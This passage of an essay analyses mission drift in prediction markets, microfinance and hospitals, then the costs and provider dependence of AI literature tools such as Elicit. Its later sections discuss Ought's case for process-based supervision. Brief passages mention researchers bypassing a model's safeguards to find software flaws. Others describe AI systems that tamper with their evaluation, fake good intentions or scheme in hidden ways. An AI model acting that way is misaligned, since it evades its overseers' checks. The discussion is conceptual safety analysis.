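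|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | $379 million | $1,872 million | 4.9 |
| Governors | $4 million | $638 million | 146 |
| President | $7,962 million | – | – |
| All contests | $8,458 million | $2,692 million | 0.3 |

The bottom row mostly reflects the lack of a presidential race in 2026, so it is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks. Traders have already put $3.1 billion into markets on the 2028 presidential election. Markets on Congress give a fairer comparison, and trading in them grew almost fivefold. Over roughly the same period, monthly trading on the two exchanges rose about 65-fold, from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Markets on Congress therefore became a much smaller share of the business even as they grew.

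Even the fivefold growth is hard to attribute to sports, because other factors would have raised the numbers without any sports contracts. Kalshi won its lawsuit over election contracts only in autumn 2024, so it had little time to sell them before that vote. Congressional races also get more attention in a midterm year than in a presidential one, and 36 states elected governors in 2026, compared with 11 in 2024.

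Other evidence suggests that many sports bettors don't move on to other questions. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* reports that the value of open contracts on three platforms fell from about $2 billion to $1.2 billion during July, as the World Cup ended. Some fall was inevitable once the World Cup contracts paid out, but traders evidently didn't put all their winnings immediately into other questions. Pew Research Center's *Sports traders tend to be more active* followed nearly 12,000 Polymarket accounts for six weeks. The median sports trader made 69 trades, compared with 13 for the median politics trader, so an exchange that earns fees on trades has more reason to recruit sports traders.

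The argument that sports fund election markets is easier to accept, though it may not matter much. At Kalshi's average fee, all the trading on the midterms would have earned the two exchanges a total of about $32 million. Kalshi collected $35.8 million in fees on one September weekend, by Tupikova's figures, so sports could certainly pay for election markets. But a market on a Senate seat costs an exchange very little to run, and Kalshi's markets outside sports already bring in $1 billion a year, which suggests they don't need the subsidy.

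A real subsidy would go to questions that few people want to bet on. Kalshi might, for example, pay skilled traders to keep an accurate price on whether a new malaria vaccine will pass its trials. It has instead announced that its latest $1 billion will go toward attracting institutional customers and adding indices, a type of futures contract on single stocks, and markets on the price of computing power. The computing-power markets could be quite informative, but the rest mainly gives people more things to trade.

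If sports betting does subsidize better public forecasts, young bettors are probably paying a good part of that subsidy. Kalshi and Polymarket accept customers at 18, Roberts notes, while conventional sportsbooks usually can't accept them until 21. Gouker (2026) reports in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* that investigators for New York's city council found disproportionately large net losses among young people and individual account holders.

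Still, a small part of a huge business can benefit the public more than the whole of a tiny one. An essay in Asterisk proposes judging the markets by whether companies, journalists and policymakers want the forecasts, since it may be that only bettors use them. There is some evidence that others do. At a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, one speaker cited a Federal Reserve paper finding that some of Kalshi's economic markets gave better readings on unemployment and consumer prices. To be useful, a market on inflation needs enough informed traders to correct a bad price, and it can have them even if it accounts for only 1% of the exchange's volume.

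Whether Kalshi has drifted from its mission depends on what one thinks the mission was. When Front Office Sports (2026) asked chief executive Tarek Mansour about the decision to add sports, he said, "we think about what our customers are asking for". An ordinary company would need no other reason. The public purpose came mostly from the economists who had argued for prediction markets, and no law or charter obliged Kalshi to adopt it. Kalshi has moved far from that purpose, because its paying users, what they use it for and its new features have all shifted towards gambling. But the markets the economists wanted do exist and are bigger than before.

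The Supreme Court is due to hear a case that could stop the exchanges from offering sports contracts outside state gambling law. The result may soon provide a better test than trading volumes of the defenders' claim that sports contracts sustain the markets on inflation and elections. The defenders would be right if those markets also lost their traders once sports contracts disappeared, and wrong if the traders stayed.

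### Microfinance: small loans at high prices

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom banks ignore, often women running tiny businesses. If it costs $25 to visit a borrower and keep the accounts, that is 25% of a $100 loan but only 2.5% of a $1,000 loan. A lender that wants more profit can therefore look for slightly richer clients who take larger loans, which is why a rising average loan size counts as a sign of mission drift.

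Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, looked for signs of mission drift in 379 lenders from 74 countries, with up to eleven years of data. They had no comparison group, so they compared lenders with one another and followed the industry over time. The average loan had not grown across the industry as a whole. Lenders also had not shifted towards city clients, or from group loans to individual loans, which usually go to better-off people.

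However, lenders that made more profit per client tended to make larger loans. Lenders with high costs per client did too, so an organisation can protect its poorest borrowers by becoming more efficient. The study is limited because all 379 lenders had obtained ratings from outside agencies, and lenders that let outsiders inspect them may be the least likely to drift unnoticed.

An industry average can also hide what happens to the few lenders that change their legal form. *From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017) tracked nonprofit lenders that became companies with shareholders and found that their average loans grew after the change. Interest rates also fell, so clients who kept their access paid less to borrow. Larger loans don't prove that a lender has abandoned poor clients. *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) explains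 that a lender may be giving bigger loans to old clients who have repaid earlier ones, or using profits from richer clients to reach more poor ones.

Compartamos, a Mexican lender, is the most famous case, though the usual sign of mission drift would not have revealed it. It began as a nonprofit in 1990, became a company in 2000 and sold shares to the public in April 2007. Richard Rosenberg studied the sale that year for CGAP, a microfinance research group at the World Bank. Existing shareholders sold 30% of the company for roughly $450 million; they had originally invested about $6 million in the whole company. None of the proceeds went to the company. Borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest, including tax.

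Compartamos was still serving the people it had set out to serve. It lent a few hundred dollars at a time, almost entirely to women, and had grown from about 60,000 clients in 2000 to more than 600,000. Its critics objected to the price of its loans. Muhammad Yunus, whose Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made microfinance famous, thought Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender it was meant to replace. The company's defenders answered that high profits had financed the growth and that public-purpose organisations, including the original nonprofit, owned about two-thirds of the shares before the sale.

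A later experiment suggests both positions were overstated. *Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) studied Compartamos's expansion into randomly chosen areas of northern Mexico, using a survey conducted afterwards of more than 16,000 households there and in comparison areas. It found modest benefits, no transformation in people's lives, and little sign that the expensive loans did widespread harm.

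### Hospitals: what changes when the owner changes

Hospitals offer a cleaner comparison, because many American hospitals have switched from nonprofit or public to for-profit ownership while serving the same town. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared changes at 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with changes at 631 matched hospitals that did not.

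The converted hospitals became more profitable and, on the measures most people would choose first, did not drift from their mission. Their total margin improved by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the comparison group. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, changed by about the same amount in both groups, as did the share of patients who received the recommended care and the share who were poor, Black or Hispanic.

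Part of the explanation may be that the change of ownership didn't change the hospitals' source of income. A nonprofit hospital and a nearby for-profit one bill the same insurers for the same operations, so they already face similar incentives. This fits Weisbrod's argument about sources of income.

Newer studies are less reassuring. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) examined 51 hospitals bought by private equity funds, which usually borrow heavily to buy a company and aim to sell it within several years. Complications that hospitals are supposed to prevent, mainly falls and infections from tubes placed in large veins, rose by 25% relative to 259 matched hospitals. Deaths in hospital did not rise, but the patients were somewhat younger than before, which may have hidden some harm.

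Access for poor patients can suffer too. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) examined 258 public hospitals that were privatized. Profits rose, and the hospitals admitted fewer patients, particularly those on Medicaid. Medicaid insures people with low incomes and tends to pay hospitals less than other insurers do. Joynt and colleagues had found no such fall. The most likely reason for the difference is that a public hospital often treats unprofitable patients because a local government expects it to, and a private owner has no reason to continue. A nonprofit may already have been limiting its losses on such patients before it converted.

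So the findings depend on the kind of owner and on which outcome researchers measure. Researchers who measured only death rates would have found no harm from private equity ownership.

### Which of these conditions hold for reasoning tools

Three conditions explain much of the variation between these cases: whether the paying user can judge quality, whether poorer users bring in less than they cost, and whether outsiders measure the result. The last three rows of the table, on reasoning tools, are judgements rather than findings, because nobody has run a comparable study on those tools.

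| | Can the paying user judge quality? | Do poorer users bring in less than they cost? | Do outsiders measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | Yes, a bet pays or it doesn't | No, small bettors are profitable | Accuracy often, usefulness rarely |
| Microfinance | Partly, though interest is hard to compare | Yes, unless interest is high | Loan size often, borrowers' welfare rarely |
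| Hospitals | Hardly | Often, if they are on Medicaid | Deaths and many complications |
| Literature assistants | Not for missing papers | Free users do | Now and then |
| AI forecasting tools | Yes, once events have happened | Free users do | Yes, where forecasts are public |
| Tools for strategic decisions | Hardly | Probably, if each user needs a lot of help | Almost never |

Forecasting tools look safest from mission drift because their accuracy can be measured. Anyone can check whether Kalshi's prices are accurate, which probably keeps them accurate on football as well as on inflation, but this has no effect on which questions the exchange promotes. A company selling AI forecasts could likewise have an excellent public record and spend nearly all its effort predicting retail sales for hedge funds.

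Serving poor users costs less with software than with lending. A microfinance lender has to send someone to each village, whereas a company that makes a literature assistant can give students the search engine it has already built for Pfizer. Someone still has to pay for the computing time students use. A search costs little, but screening thousands of papers with a large model costs much more, which is presumably one reason companies keep such features for subscribers. If computing keeps getting cheaper, free access should be one of the easier promises to keep. It is harder to promise that the shared product will be good at what students need, because it was built to meet Pfizer's needs.

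Compartamos shows the risk of judging a tool by who uses it. It kept its poor clients, and the dispute was over changes to the terms it offered them. Similarly, a literature assistant could keep as many students on its free plan as ever while the plan became worse at finding contrary evidence. Counting users would not reveal this, just as average loan size did not reveal the interest rate.

Literature assistants resemble hospitals in that users can't easily see the failures that matter most, such as missing trials or infections. Researchers could find the extra falls and infections in hospitals because Medicare pays the bills and therefore holds records on millions of stays. (Medicare also penalises hospitals for some of these complications, so measurement alone evidently doesn't prevent them.) Evidence on literature assistants, by contrast, comes from the companies' own evaluations and from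 occasional tests like Lau and Golder's, which cover a few reviews and go out of date when the company updates its software.

An agency that buys such a tool could fill some of this gap at modest cost. Suppose a guideline body runs 40 reviews a year with the software and repeats four of them by hand, chosen at random after the software has finished. At an invented but plausible $100,000 per manual review, this would cost $400,000 a year. If the body published the results every year, it would eventually have what the hospital researchers had, a series that began before the owners or customers changed. Four reviews a year would reveal a collapse in coverage fairly quickly but would take much longer to reveal a slow decline, so several agencies would do better to pool their checks.

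## Depending on the companies that make the models

Most reasoning tools pass the difficult work to a language model from a frontier model provider, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains the most capable general models and sells access to them. The provider can change the price, withdraw the model or alter how it answers, so yearly checks on a literature assistant could reveal a fall in quality that its maker did not cause. The provider may also sell its own research product to the same customers.

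### Where one question goes

Suppose a nurse asks Elicit whether a new migraine drug causes fewer side effects than an older one. Elicit now searches 138 million papers and returns up to 1,000 per question. An abstract is usually enough to tell whether a paper is about the right drug, but side effects often appear only in a table in the full text, which may be behind a paywall.

A language model then screens the papers. With 1,000 papers and five criteria, it makes 5,000 judgements before extracting any data. Each judgement costs money because providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The nurse sees one website and one price, but several other organisations have affected the answer.

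| Supplier | Price | Access | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Charges per token | Can withdraw a model or limit who uses it | Decides how the model answers and what it refuses |
| Cloud company that resells the model | May have its own terms | Loses the model when the provider withdraws it | Has little influence |
| Public index, such as PubMed | Usually free | Sets rules for heavy use | Chooses which journals to cover |
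| Publisher | May charge for full texts | Can refuse a licence | Corrects and retracts papers |
| Chat assistant that calls the tool | Charges the user separately | Can drop the tool | Decides when to call it and how to present the results |

The last row applies when people reach the tool through another company's product. Undermind, a rival literature assistant, also works inside Claude and ChatGPT, and Elicit opened similar connections in July 2026. This can save a small company money, since the chat assistant does much of the reading and writing at someone else's expense. But the assistant could also start calling a competitor's tool instead, possibly without the user ever noticing.

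### What the model bill leaves

Elicit's Pro plan works out at $49 a month. Suppose a typical subscriber uses $30 of model calls, a figure invented for illustration. That leaves $19, or 39%, for engineers, servers and everything else. American businesses were recently paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). At that price, $30 would buy about 44 million tokens.

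This margin could improve quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year. Another year at that rate would cut the $30 bill to $2.31 and raise the margin to 95%. If the company then replaced its simple search with an agent that made ten times as many calls, the bill would be $23 and the margin 53%.

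A company's margin is 1 − cu/(pf), where p is the subscription price, c the current model bill, f the factor by which model prices fall and u the factor by which usage grows. If model prices fall 13-fold but usage also grows 13-fold, the margin stays the same.

A second estimate is much less encouraging. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices and found that the price per token at a given capability level fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

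| What happens in a year | Model bill per subscriber | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $30 | 39% |
| Prices fall 13-fold | $2.31 | 95% |
| Prices fall 13-fold, ten times the calls | $23 | 53% |
| Prices fall 40% | $18 | 63% |
| Prices fall 40%, ten times the calls | $180 | A loss of $131 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. Zhu measured how prices relate to capability across the whole market, which includes many models that are poor value. A builder can get near the 13-fold figure only by always using the cheapest model that is good enough.

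Few builders will manage that, because it means constantly switching models. A company that stayed with one model would have saved very little, since the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. Nearly all the savings came from new models that could do more for a similar price. Half of the total price drop came in February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026. A company that always moved to a typical newer model would have paid slightly more, since the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

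How fast costs fall also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Language models have long been able to spot whether a study used a placebo, so the cost of that task will probably fall more slowly than the cost of this year's hardest work.

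None of these figures includes the cost of people's work. One reader, Mira, replied to Roodman and Bye that finished work also needs retries, checks and a human to sign it off, and that the total cost probably falls much more slowly. A review team still has to check the software's decisions, however cheap they are. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering the AI companies' losses. If much of it does, some of the savings could disappear when those investors want profits.

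### Elicit starts to meter usage

Elicit used to measure subscribers' usage in workflows. According to its *Workflow-Based Subscriptions & Workflow FAQ*, a report or systematic review counted as one workflow, however many papers the user screened. If screening cost one cent per paper, another invented figure, a review of 200 papers would cost Elicit $2. A review of 5,000 papers, the Pro plan's maximum, would cost it $50, more than the subscriber pays for the month.

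On 30 June 2026 Elicit's *A more powerful Research Agent, with updated usage limits* announced a monthly pool of usage instead of a count of workflows. The research agent, reports and systematic reviews all draw on the pool, and larger jobs use more of it. Subscription prices stayed the same, and Elicit expects that most users will never reach the limit. Pro and Scale subscribers who do can buy more usage in steps of $100. Elicit says the old count no longer fits because a quick answer and an analysis of a large dataset are "worlds apart". In September it added Routines, which let the agent look for new evidence on a schedule while the user does something else. Selling that for a flat fee would be risky. The problem also affects companies outside research tools, such as Atlassian, which makes office software and began enforcing limits on AI use in December 2026.

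The pool is fairer to people who ask small questions, because they no longer help pay for other people's enormous reviews. But being careful can use up more of a user's allowance. Usage can depend on whether a review covers full texts or only abstracts, and whether the user picks fast or thorough screening. Elicit recommends leaving figure extraction off to save usage. A student near the limit therefore has a reason to choose the quicker option.

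It would be hard to call this mission drift, because a nonprofit with the same bill would also have to ration its most expensive features unless donors paid for unlimited use.

### Nineteen days without a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was only for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government sent the company an order under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

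According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead attributed the export controls to the way the company had responded to the government's concerns. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The dispute had nothing to do with literature reviews or forecasts, and no maker of tools for either could have prevented it.

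The direct damage to reasoning tools was probably small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A company that had just adopted Fable could go back to an older model. An order against a model that tools had relied on for a year would have done far more harm.

The way the suspension happened is more worrying than the damage it did. Customers got no notice, and those who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost the model too. The order also covered foreigners wherever they were, which would include the Danish nurse. If Anthropic had found a way to check nationality, the companies building on its models might have had to check their users as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

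OpenAI was affected too. On 26 June, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, though an executive order ten days before the Anthropic shutdown had disclaimed any such requirement. The Center often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. The administration has not published its framework for new models, so even which models it covers is unclear, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Lawfare). A builder planning to launch a product on next year's best model can't know whether that model will be available on launch day.

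Access can also depend on a provider's terms. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admits that this has "real costs" with customers. A drug company that uploads unpublished trials may not allow its data to be retained, and Elicit would then have to use a different model for that client.

### When the same question gets a different answer

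Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic warned that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and the user gets a notice. A research agent may write code to analyse a dataset, so two steps of one analysis could come from different models. Readers can't know this happened unless the tool passes on the notice.

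Model replacement is the more common problem. In December 2025, Elicit found that Claude Opus 4.5 was better at extracting data and writing reports than Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. A manual systematic review takes six to eighteen months, so a team that always used the latest Opus could have changed models three times before finishing. Providers eventually retire old models, after which outsiders can no longer run them.

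Systematic reviewers describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. Suppose a model screens 5,000 papers, keeping 50 and rejecting 4,950, and a new model reverses 2% of the decisions in each group. The new model drops one of the 50 and adds 99 others, so the list grows from 50 papers to 148, even though the two models agree on 98% of the decisions.

Elicit calls its systematic reviews "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step". The record lets a reader see why the software excluded a paper, even years later, but the reader may be unable to repeat that decision if the model has been retired. Human reviewers aren't perfectly repeatable either, and two librarians given the same question will run somewhat different searches. The problem is worse for a guideline that an agency updates every year, because a longer list of studies could result from either new evidence or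 a new model. Before switching models, the agency could screen last year's papers with both and publish the differences.

### Suppliers that want the same customers

In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*. At the academic price of $468 a year, 100,000 subscriptions to Elicit Pro would bring in $46.8 million a year. Most of these researchers would never have subscribed to Elicit, but those who might have can now get a good assistant free from a company that would charge Elicit for the same models.

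A provider also has a cost advantage, since it pays only for computing while a builder pays the provider's full price. If the $30 of calls in the earlier example cost the provider $15 to run, it could sell an identical product for $34 and earn the same $19. The builder would have to compete on something other than price.

Elicit faces this risk even in the drug industry, its best market. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, thinks smaller specialist companies have little time to show that they offer something the labs can't simply build or buy. Large drug companies can act on early gains from working with the labs without waiting for trial results.

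Publishers are also competing, with the advantage that they own the papers. Elsevier announced its research assistant, LeapSpace, in November 2025. *Elsevier Launches LeapSpace* (2025) describes a collection of more than 100 million abstracts and other records, along with over 15 million full-text articles and books from Elsevier and other publishers. By June 2026 the full-text collection had passed 20 million, according to *Elsevier Expands LeapSpace™ with New Agentic Capabilities* (2026), and Elsevier had added a feature called Claim Radar. Elicit has more papers in its index, but full texts are more useful for a question about side effects. Customers of Elsevier's earlier assistant were to get LeapSpace automatically, so universities that already subscribed would not have to choose a new tool.

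LeapSpace shows users where sources contradict each other, and an advisory board is supposed to keep its algorithms neutral between publishers. The board is a sensible precaution because a publisher earns money when people read and cite its journals. It would therefore have a reason to rank them slightly higher, and users would hardly notice.

Outsiders should be testing whether a specialist tool can still do better, but most current comparisons come from the companies themselves. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) tests Elicit against four general search services (Exa, Brave, Parallel and Perplexity) on BioASQ, a standard set of biomedical questions with known relevant papers. Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of those papers, compared with 40.3% for the next-best service. Prasad works for Elicit but took some care to be fair, such as restricting the other services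 to academic sources so that ordinary web pages wouldn't crowd out the papers.

But each service received every question only once, exactly as written. A modern chat assistant reads the results and searches again with different words, which might close much of that gap. The test shows that Elicit has a better search engine for this purpose, but not that a nurse would get a better answer from Elicit than from a chat assistant using one of the other services.

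Elicit's evaluation on 994 Cochrane reviews also reports 97% for screening abstracts and 99% for screening full texts, besides the 95% for search. If each figure is the share of eligible studies kept at that step, about 91% would remain after all three. This is impressive, but about one study in eleven would still be lost, and the evaluation doesn't show what a general model would have missed.

The closest independent evidence covers only general models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six it tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of employees on real tasks from its own work. A product that makes a model more careful could still help, though Epoch did not test whether specialist tools do better.

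A specialist company's most lasting advantages are probably in the duller parts of the job. It can apply the same criteria to every paper, keep a record that a regulator will accept, and negotiate access to full texts. It can also choose whichever provider's model works best, while OpenAI is unlikely to recommend Claude to its users even if Claude is better at reading trials. Summarising papers or drafting reports is a weaker basis for a company, because every new model does it better without the company's help.

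### What small groups should build

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, offers two tests for whether work on epistemic tools will last. Builders should avoid problems that more computing power will solve anyway, and problems that companies already have strong reasons to work on, such as making AI agents better in general. The first test reflects what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods designed by hand.

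By these tests, a nonprofit shouldn't spend its grant on a slightly better way of summarising papers. Finnveden prefers experiments that test which arguments and which ways of splitting up a question help people reach the truth when nobody can check the answer directly. Ought's early experiments had a similar aim. Another suggestion is to have AI write large numbers of forecasting questions and later work out the answers, which would produce data for training and testing forecasters.

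Finnveden allows that short-lived work can be worthwhile if it impresses AI companies and governments. They will probably be the first to have very powerful AI, and their decisions will matter most, so it would help if they already took AI advice seriously. For example, a forecasting tool for a finance ministry could be worth building even if it became obsolete in a year.

Forethought argued in a 2026 article that as AI takes over more of the research and engineering, an organisation with a large computing budget will be able to turn it directly into better tools. The strongest epistemic tools may then come from whoever has the most money, even if a small charity has better intentions and a two-year head start. Forethought would like the builders to be both rich and public-spirited, but expects few organisations to be both. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller groups with better incentives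 publish evaluations of other people's tools. This could be cheaper than building tools, and it would give the large companies a reason to improve what the evaluators measure.

The cost argument looks right for literature reviews. Testing five tools twice on each of 50 reviews would take 500 runs. At a hypothetical $30 a run, they would cost $15,000, which is small next to the $22 million Elicit raised in 2025. Cochrane and others have already done the expensive part, which is finding the eligible studies by hand.

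The evaluators would need to get reviews before publication, so that the models couldn't have been trained on them. Zhu could check nine of the older benchmarks for this problem, and six showed signs consistent with test questions having leaked into the training data. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three methods it roughly halved the measured contribution of rising capability. A public league table based on old reviews might therefore rank the tools correctly and still mislead a hospital about whether the best one is worth twice the price.

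Evaluation is hardest for the tools that most need it, such as those used to plan a government's AI strategy, because nobody has a list of correct answers. Finnveden suggests instead testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions on related topics after talking to an AI system. An evaluator could have 200 officials use a strategy tool, then ask them factual questions that the tool hadn't directly answered. If they did worse than officials who had only read a briefing, that would be a serious warning, although doing better wouldn't prove that the strategy was good.

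There are also good reasons to keep building. Forethought thinks developers could make several very useful tools with existing models but haven't. It also expects early tools to shape what people trust, and warns that careful builders could leave that advantage to careless ones. It seems sensible for a small group to build tools that interest no company, and to evaluate those that already interest several.

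### Ways to depend less on one provider

A tool that can run on models from three companies can keep working if it loses access to one, and can save money by switching when a cheaper model arrives. But someone has to check that every step still works after a switch. If a tool has 20 steps and each takes an engineer two days to test, a switch takes 40 working days, or about two months. Anthropic released new Opus models at roughly that rate in early 2026, so an engineer who tested each one would have little time for other work. Automated tests help a great deal, but someone has to write them first. A company with venture money can afford this more easily than a charity with three engineers, which might do better to keep a backup only for the steps where an error would be worst.

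Switching providers also helps less if the cause of lost access is political. The US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, so a builder may lose access to two American providers at the same time.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give better protection. Nobody can take back a copy that a hospital already has, and the hospital can run it unchanged for ten years. It can also repeat an old review, so long as it has kept the papers and settings. These models are somewhat less capable, however. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A model that far behind is probably good enough to check whether a trial used a placebo, but it may not be good enough to assess a subtle argument about what the trial means.

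Renting a suitable machine around the clock at an assumed $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, about as much as 30 Pro subscriptions bring in. A busy company can spread this cost over thousands of users, but a small nonprofit may pay more per question than a provider would charge, unless it runs the machine only when it has a batch of papers to screen. Open models still suit nonprofits well because they make it easier for others to repeat a review, which a donor may value but most subscribers won't pay extra for.

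Builders benefit from open models even if they never use them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the extra price charged for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, collapsed within two quarters after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open one. It describes open models as an implicit ceiling on what other model companies can charge.

A builder can also invest in its own tests and data, which remain useful whichever model it rents. Companies have an advantage over nonprofits in collecting data, because thousands of paying users correct their software's mistakes every day, but they have less reason to share it. Forethought advises starting to collect data now, because recording how experts reach a judgement takes human time that faster AI can't shorten much. A grant could fund a nonprofit to record how policy analysts reach their judgements and publish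 the results, which would remain useful after the current models were gone.

Donated credits are the quickest way for a nonprofit to reduce its model costs, but also the least secure. Suppose a provider gives a nonprofit free model calls worth $30 a month for each of 10,000 users, or $3.6 million a year. If the gift ends after two years and prices have fallen 13-fold each year, the nonprofit faces a yearly bill of about $21,000, which it could raise from a few donors. If prices have fallen by only 40% a year, the bill is about $1.3 million, and the nonprofit may have to close the service or find investors. Nonprofits can probably get such gifts more easily than companies can. But an organisation that evaluates AI tools would do better to pay for its own calls, because the gifts would come from the companies whose products it grades.

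## Whether safety-funded tools speed up AI in general

Software that helps people reason can also help them build more powerful AI, and its makers may pay a model company millions of dollars. A capabilities externality is a project's unintended contribution to the general power of AI systems or the speed of their development. The problem is especially awkward for makers of epistemic tools because many of their donors give out of concern that AI is advancing too fast.

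Suppose a foundation gives a charity $500,000 to build a planning assistant for government ministries. The charity finds a way to stop a language model from losing track of a long plan, and publishes it. A model company then uses the method in its next model. The method helps ministries plan a little better, but it also does the same for every AI agent that runs on the new model.

A tool could speed up AI by at least five routes, and each needs different evidence.

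| Route | How it would work | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied methods | A model company adopts a technique from the tool's makers | A lab credits the technique, and its models improve at unrelated tasks |
| Revenue | The makers pay a provider, which spends the money on stronger models | The makers' model bill as a share of the provider's revenue |
| Benchmarks and training data | Labs train models on the makers' tests or examples | Sales or licences to labs, and better scores on fresh tasks afterwards |
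| Staff | People learn their trade on the project, then leave to build stronger AI | Where former staff go, compared with similar people who never worked there |
| Help to AI researchers | People who develop models use the tool in their work | The share of users who do such work, and a trial of how much time they save |

Every case also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the charity's funding. If a lab copies a method that its own staff would have found six months later, the charity has brought that method forward by only six months.

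### Ought's bet on supervising the process

The first route is hard to judge for Elicit because Ought, the nonprofit where Elicit began, wanted AI companies to copy its methods. Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes two ways of building an AI system. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together until the final results score well. DeepMind's MuZero learned chess and Go this way, without studying human games. One of its parts looks like a model of the world, but it only has to help the whole system win, so nobody can assume that it works as one.

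In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise each step. If a user asks whether to take iron supplements, for example, the system would first clarify which supplement and which benefit the user has in mind. It would then search for studies and check whether each one covers similar people, assigns treatments at random and has a low risk of bias. Finally, it would summarise the studies that pass, or broaden the question and search again if none do. Users can trust the answer because the steps make sense, even if they never find out how the supplements would have affected them.

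Ought expected most real systems to fall in between. For example, an AI business adviser could imitate decisions that look good to a careful human supervisor, and use predicted profits only to choose between those that look equally good.

Ought's short-term argument was about which abilities AI would acquire first. A developer can learn within a day whether a change makes people watch more videos, but has to wait 30 years to score a 30-year forecast. Training on outcomes therefore favours persuasion and entertainment over policy and long-range planning. If people can check the reasoning without waiting for the outcome, AI can help with policy and planning too. Ought called this an advantage in "differential capabilities".

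The long-term argument was about safety. Developers can't measure whether a result is good in every way that matters, so they measure whether it seems good. Tampering with that measurement might be easier for a sufficiently capable system than doing the work. Ought thought tampering would be less likely if people understood the role of each part of the system and no part had much hidden memory.

Ought also thought the choice would be hard to reverse. A company can nearly always improve a system's score by training its parts together, but each round of training makes it less clear what any one part does. Ought conceded that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones, but it considered the wider outcome undecided. It argued that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would want process-based systems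 for the most important uses, and someone would need to have already worked out how to build them.

Two readers' objections remain persuasive. One asked why a company would keep the parts separate when it would face strong pressure to optimise for the final result. This reader thought companies would do so only if they could save money by reusing the parts in many products. The other doubted the safety argument itself, since a system trained for one known result might be easier to predict than thousands of lines of human-designed steps. If so, people should spend their limited time on specifying the result better.

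### "Why do you think this won't kill us all?"

In Ought's August 2022 question session, a participant asked whether safety-funded tools speed up AI in general, adding that planning through complicated, vague problems was exactly what people feared AI would learn to do. Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, replied that the danger was AI that could plan but nobody could direct towards good ends. He said Ought was trying to prevent that by not training all the parts of a system towards a single score, because such training can't distinguish a system with good intentions from one that fakes them.

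The questioner then asked what would happen if the parts were misaligned, or if they combined into something that pursued the wrong goal very effectively. Stuhlmüller said that small models would have less capacity for hidden scheming, and that developers could test them more thoroughly on narrow tasks. He admitted that Ought couldn't avoid end-to-end training entirely, because it was what he called machine learning's "magic juice".

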